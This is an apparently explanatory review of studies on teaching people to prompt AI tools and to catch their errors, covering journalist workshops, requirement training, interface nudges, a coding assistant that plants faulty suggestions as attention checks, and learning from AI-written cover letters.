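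Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of their sessions and found that 68% said they learned more with AI. People who handed over whole tasks more often were about as likely to say this as everyone else. But Anthropic accepts that skills can erode even while people report learning more. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a randomised study in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The quiz tested programming, not prompting, but the result is a reason to be wary of using self-reports to measure learning.

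Researchers would get stronger evidence by following everyone who signs up, including those who leave, and comparing each person's early and later attempts at similar tasks. They would have to keep the model the same, or they could mistake its improvement for the user's. Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, but it would also need an independent check on whether the answers were right.

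Experience alone is most likely to teach people about mistakes they can see. A beginner whose program crashes finds out within seconds and can try another prompt. An employee who asks a chatbot about a tax deduction may not learn that it was invalid until the tax authority writes to her, perhaps a year later, when she may no longer remember what she asked.

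## Trials of training and of changes to the interface

People learn slowly if they have to wait for the tax authority to point out their mistakes. Researchers have tried to speed this up in three ways, each of which affects a different part of the simple model of detection and repair. Teaching people to write better prompts produces fewer flawed drafts and more successful follow-ups. Training them to notice flaws raises the detection rate. Changing the software to slow people down, so that they accept its answers less readily, raises the share of answers they check.

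A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a course on prompting might also make people trust the answers more.

### A workshop for journalists

Most prompting courses teach general techniques. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested one such course, a two-hour workshop, on 29 science journalists in Switzerland. The journalists learned to give the model examples of good output, ask it to reason in steps, and refine a prompt over several rounds. Before and after the workshop, each used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn a research summary into a social media post of up to 280 characters. One summary was about psychiatric hospital treatment and later suicidal behaviour, and the other was about gun violence and suicidal thoughts among Black adults in the United States. Half started with the hospital study and half with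 the gun violence study.

The journalists used some of what they had learned. The number who refined their prompt over several rounds rose from 16 to 21, and their rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, though this could be chance. In the discussion afterwards, the journalists complained about ChatGPT's style and likened its output to a "secondary school dissertation". The researchers think that repeated use made the journalists more aware of the model's limits, in which case the lower rating may reflect better judgement.

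Four academics scored the posts without knowing which ones came after the workshop. They added points for depth, such as mentioning a limitation of the study, and subtracted a point for each factual error or misleading statement. The table shows the average scores for each half of the group.

| Journalists | Hospital study | Gun violence study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about the hospital study before the workshop and gun violence after it | −1.31 | −0.62 |
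| Wrote about gun violence before the workshop and the hospital study after it | −0.69 | 0.13 |

The workshop seems to have improved posts about the hospital study, from −1.31 to −0.69, but worsened posts about gun violence, from 0.13 to −0.62. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest this happened because the workshop's examples had more in common with clinical research than with gun violence, or because ChatGPT became vaguer when journalists pressed it on a sensitive subject.

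A simpler explanation is that the journalists in the bottom row were better at the task. Different journalists wrote the "before" and "after" posts about each study, and those in the bottom row scored higher on both. If they were better by about 0.7 points, the results would look almost the same even if the workshop had no effect. The average of the two changes is −0.07, so there is no sign that the workshop improved the posts overall. The paper also describes the two changes as non-significant in the text but gives p-values below 0.05 for them in a table.

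More of the journalists refined their prompts after the workshop, but their posts did not clearly get better. Another 285 people rated the posts on qualities such as clarity and engagement, and the ratings mostly changed little. This result is consistent with the prediction that prompting tips help little when people can't see what is wrong with a draft, but the trial was too small to confirm it. The researchers estimate that they would have needed 222 participants to detect an effect of the size they observed. They also had no untrained group, so they can't separate the effect of the workshop from that of doing the task a second time.

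### Teaching people to state requirements

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* that many courses teach the wrong skill. Software can increasingly add standard techniques to a prompt automatically, but users still have to say what they want. The researchers therefore trained people to state requirements, the conditions the output must meet, such as starting with a one-line summary.

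Researchers randomly assigned 30 people who were new to prompting either to training in stating requirements or to a standard prompting tutorial. Before and after the instruction, participants saw a small application in use, such as a travel adviser or a customised game of noughts and crosses, and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The researchers scored each prompt by averaging how many of the application's requirements it stated correctly and how many of the application's features appeared in the model's output. Scores improved by 20% in the group that practised stating requirements and by 1% in the other group.

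During the training, learners described a version of the game Tetris and an email proofreader, and got feedback on their mistakes. If a learner asked for a board with six rows and eight columns when the example had eight rows and six columns, a tutoring chatbot would suggest checking the dimensions. The software could also produce the game with the wrong board to show the result of the mistake. If the learner forgot the title, the chatbot might ask what was at the top of the board. Once a requirement was right, the learner saw how an expert had worded it.

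This is some of the best evidence that novice AI users can learn to write better prompts, because the researchers assigned people at random and the comparison group also received training. However, people worked out requirements from examples in both the requirement training and the test, so some of the difference may come from practice at that kind of exercise.

The exercises also suited novices because Ma and colleagues deliberately chose applications that needed no specialist knowledge, and the examples showed everything a prompt had to mention. The tutoring chatbot could spot omissions because experts had already listed the requirements. The employee with the home office has neither a correct tax answer to work from nor a list of the facts the answer depends on.

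Broader instruction may also help. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a 2025 Microsoft review, describes graduate students who learned how AI systems work and watched demonstrations of writing with them. They completed professional memos 64.5% faster, and their grades rose from B+ to A. The memos required them to evaluate sources, so the better grades probably reflect more than a smoother style. But the course taught both how AI works and how to write with it, so it is impossible to tell which helped.

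### Coaching people as they type

Software can also advise people while they write a prompt. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an image generator that warns users about stereotypes before it produces a picture. In one example, a user asks for beautiful girls in a forest. The tool explains that the prompt reinforces the idea that female beauty is mainly physical, and suggests "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

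The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to this inclusive coaching, "detailed prompt coaching" or no coaching, and asked them to create an image of any character. People who received inclusive coaching reported more awareness of bias in AI than those without coaching. They were also more confident than either other group that they could write effective prompts. But both kinds of coaching made the tool more frustrating to use. A simple request for a cute toad triggered one warning, and some people resented the "slap on the wrist".

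Penn State reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and all of them are self-reported. Some participants complained that the tool warned them about bias but still produced biased images, so their greater confidence may not have been justified. The coaching was also about inclusiveness, which is easier to check from a prompt's wording than accuracy is.

### When advice on prompting backfires

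An early experiment suggests that prompting advice can do harm when the AI is wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to do business tasks without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

About half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands it should focus on. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, because the spreadsheet was misleading without details from the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview.

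The harm from having GPT-4 is clearer than the harm from the overview. With roughly 125 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the overview may have encouraged people to give GPT-4 more of the analysis. That would also explain why consultants with the overview did slightly better than those with GPT-4 alone on other tasks that suited the model. A good current model might well solve the 2023 case, but the same harm could occur on any task that a newer model gets wrong.

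None of the consultants was a novice in business, yet many still accepted a bad recommendation. A prompting course for beginners should therefore include some tasks where the AI fails, and test whether people notice. The journalists' workshop covered the risks of language models at the end, but neither of its two tasks was designed to make the model fail.

### Practice at spotting bad suggestions

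Students usually learn from examples of what works, but MacNeil, Prather and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering Responsible AI Use Through Negative Expertise* that teaching what does not work may be just as important. They call this knowledge "negative expertise" and connect it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that thinking well requires knowing a good deal about "what not to think".

One quiz, built to look like an ordinary programming tool, gives students a description of a problem and then three code suggestions, one correct and two wrong. Students have limited time and a limited number of attempts to choose the right one. Unlike a prompting course, the quiz gives them direct practice in the skill that the detection rate measures. It also shows them quickly and reliably whether they judged correctly, which everyday use often doesn't.

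Prather, MacNeil and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Autocomplete*, compared versions of an exercise that showed students either one suggestion or several. Students performed better with one. Yet 68% preferred seeing several because it made them slow down and think about the line of code and the program's purpose.

The result suggests that a remedy should not be judged by how thoughtful it makes people feel. But performance during an exercise can also be a poor measure of what people learn from it. Choosing among several suggestions may simply be harder, and harder practice sometimes teaches more. To find out whether either version of the quiz improves detection, researchers would need to test students afterwards with an ordinary coding assistant and compare them with students who had never used the quiz.

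A quiz can only cover flaws its makers thought of. A student who learns to recognise a loop that stops one step too early may not get better at noticing an insecure database command. This limits what a general course in "critical thinking about AI" can achieve, and is one reason to teach the subject itself, such as programming.

### MacArthur's proposal

MacArthur wants schools to produce graduates with expertise in their own fields who can also read, write and edit well. She thinks students need plenty of practice, with guidance from teachers, before they can work effectively with what she calls an AI ghostwriter. According to Vepsäläinen and Juntunen, she argues similarly in her 2025 article that critical reading, writing and editing are essential for questioning AI output.

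MacArthur also proposes a change to the software. On MyEssayFeedback, a platform she favours, teachers write and adapt the prompts that students use to get comments on their drafts. This avoids the novice's difficulty with prompting, since the teacher knows what to ask for, but it doesn't teach students to write their own prompts, and they still have to judge the comments. She discloses that she co-leads a project testing the platform.

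The closest thing to a test of her ideas is a classroom method called Peer and AI Review + Reflection (PAIRR). According to OEG Connect's *Peer & AI Review + Reflection (PAIRR)*, students discuss readings about AI and language, review each other's drafts, ask an AI tool to review the same drafts, compare the two sets of comments, and then revise. PAIRR's developers tried the method in ten courses with 654 students at the University of California, Davis, in 2023–24.

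Sperber, MacArthur and colleagues (2025) studied how students saw the method. Students found the AI's comments useful, and reassuring because they often matched their classmates'. The researchers also concluded that students developed AI literacy by comparing the two sets of comments.

The design is sensible because a classmate's review gives a student writer a second source to check the AI's comments against, much as the gauges let Skitka's students check the aid. When the two disagree, she knows where to look, even if she wouldn't have spotted the problem herself. But agreement is weaker evidence that the comments are right, because a classmate may know no more about the subject than she does. The study also relied on students' perceptions. Showing whether PAIRR makes students better at rejecting poor advice would require a comparison group and some deliberately bad AI comments.

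### Making people answer first

Other designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, are meant to interrupt the habit of accepting an answer. One version hides the AI's advice until the person has given their own answer, and another shows it only after a delay.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interface designs meant to make people think more carefully about an AI's advice. The 199 participants used a simulated AI that gave advice about food. They over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when they saw its advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, so using them could widen gaps between users.

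Answering before seeing the AI's answer works by making disagreements visible. If a doctor has written down one diagnosis and the AI proposes another, she has a reason to look again. Answering first helps less when the person would have made the same mistake as the AI. The employee who works from home three days a week might well guess that she can deduct her office, and the chatbot's answer would then seem to confirm her guess.

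The method is also awkward for generative AI, because people often use a chatbot to avoid writing a first draft. Someone who had to write a ten-page report beforehand would have little reason to ask a chatbot for one. A lighter version would ask users to write down only what a good report must contain. This might also help people who ask for a wedding toast without having decided what it should be like, but these trials did not test it.

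*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) cites an experiment in which people benefited more from AI explanations of maths problems if they had first tried to solve the problems themselves. Kazemitabaar (2025) argues that people learning to program will probably keep using unrestricted models because these are efficient and widely available. On this view, designers should get learners to engage with the code a model writes instead of withholding it.

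### Planting errors in a coding assistant

A tool could also keep people alert by occasionally giving them a bad suggestion on purpose. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a coding assistant called Clover that does this. It suggests one line of code at a time, which the student accepts by pressing Tab. Now and then it suggests a line that doesn't fit, such as one that lowers a counter when the student needs to raise it. Students pass this "attention check" if they ignore, change or delete the line.

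The researchers analysed data from 55 students at Temple University in Philadelphia, who had an hour to write a program and didn't know about the checks. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (*ρ* = 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Those who took longer over each suggestion tended to fail fewer, but this relationship was weaker (*ρ* = −0.26) and, with only 55 people, could be due to chance.

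The first correlation is less informative than it looks. Suppose two students accept suggestions without reading any of them, one accepting 80% and the other 20%. The first will fail about 80% of the checks and the second about 20%, though neither can tell good code from bad.

Accepting suggestions quickly may also be reasonable when checking them takes little effort. Students who spent less time on each suggestion ran their programs more often (*ρ* = −0.47), and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some of them accepted code quickly and then used the tests to see whether it worked. Failing the checks was only weakly related to how many tests the final program passed (*ρ* = −0.17).

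Clover has so far been used to measure attention. The trial had no group without the checks, so it can't show whether they made anyone more careful. The checks might do more to make students careful if the tool immediately told them when they had accepted a bad line, giving them the kind of feedback that the suggestion quiz provides. However, a student who missed both the bad line and the warning would be left with a bug that the tool had introduced.

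### Learning from the AI's own work

Lira's experiments suggest that people can learn a skill from good AI output even when they put in less effort. This challenges the assumption behind all of these remedies that readily accepting AI output is a problem.

In the first of these experiments, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. Some practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to those principles. Others practised without the tool or didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most returned a day later to rewrite another. GPT-4o scored the letters on the five principles, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters (*r* = 0.70).

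Two later experiments, with 2,997 and 2,003 people, compared the tool with other kinds of help. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better people wrote without AI after practising with it.

| Comparison group | Test | Advantage of practising with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practised alone | After practice | 0.38 |
| Practised alone | Next day | 0.41 |
| Did not practise | After practice | 0.47 |
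| Had feedback from professional editors | After practice | 0.20 |
| Searched Google for examples and tips | After practice | 0.46 |
| Only looked at a letter rewritten by AI | After practice | No significant difference |

An advantage of 0.38 standard deviations would put the average person who practised with AI ahead of about 65% of those who practised alone. The people who practised with AI used about a quarter as many keystrokes as the others. They did not think they had learned more than the others, so there was no sign that the tool inflated their view of their own skill.

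In the last row, people who only read a good letter learned as much as those who used the tool. This suggests that the tool helped by giving people a worked example, a finished piece of work that shows how the principles apply. For example, a rule such as "make reading easy" is clearer once someone has seen a dense paragraph split into four short ones.

The benefit was smaller on a more practical measure, in which other people chose which of two letters was more likely to win an interview. They picked letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone. The AI's advantage over professional editors disappeared on this measure. GPT-4o's scores may have favoured the tool because both used the same five principles.

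### When an example teaches

Other experiments have found that AI can harm learning. Microsoft's review describes high school students who completed more maths exercises with generative AI but scored 17% lower on a later test than students who had never had access to it. It also reports that, among students learning to program in Python, AI did the most harm to those who started with the least knowledge.

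Lira suggests that the subject may explain some of the difference. A reader can see short sentences and bold headings in a finished letter, whereas the answer to a maths problem doesn't reveal the steps that produced it. Motivation may matter too. Lira's participants knew they would take a paid test without AI, so they had a reason to study the example, whereas a student with homework due in an hour has more reason to copy it.

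The example also has to be good. Lira's tool did a narrow task well, so people could safely imitate it. If the employee treats the chatbot's $600 calculation as a worked example, she will learn the simplified method correctly but wrongly conclude that employees can use it. She may repeat the mistake next year without asking a chatbot. Learning from AI output therefore depends on someone, such as a teacher, having checked it.

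The tool in these experiments revised each letter automatically, so participants didn't have to write prompts, and the results don't show that people learn prompting by watching AI work. They do suggest that watching could help indirectly, since someone who has studied several good cover letters should find it easier to see what is wrong with a bad one and say what should change. Worked examples of prompts might help more directly. Ma and colleagues' training included some, showing learners expert wording when they got a requirement right, but the trial didn't test the effect of these examples separately.

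### Whether the gains last

Few of these researchers tested people again later. Lira did so after one day and found that the advantage was just as large. Bashardoust and colleagues gave the journalists their second task on the day of the workshop. A one-day delay rules out simple copying from short-term memory, but it doesn't show whether someone will still write better letters or prompts six months later. Lira's participants also used the tool only once, and people who use AI every day may stop studying its output before they send it.

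There is better evidence that training carries over to similar tasks than to very different ones. Ma and colleagues trained people on Tetris and an email proofreader and tested them on other applications, so the learners had not just memorised a list of requirements. Lira likewise tested people on new cover letters. Neither trial shows that the skill extends to a very different task, such as asking for medical advice, where the learner may not know which facts matter.

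Models also change, and some prompting skills become obsolete. The journalists learned to ask ChatGPT-3.5 to reason in steps, which newer reasoning models do without being asked. Stating requirements should remain useful for longer, because a person's goals don't depend on the model. When Ma and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, the output followed people's stated requirements more closely. Automatic rewriting also improved the prompts, but people who had practised stating requirements kept their advantage.

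That test covered a change of model but not the passage of time. OEG Connect reports that PAIRR is expanding from 2025 to 2027 with a three-year grant, which may offer a chance to study both. If some classes used only peer review, researchers could give all students the same flawed AI comments at the end of the course and again a year later, and count how many comments the students rejected.
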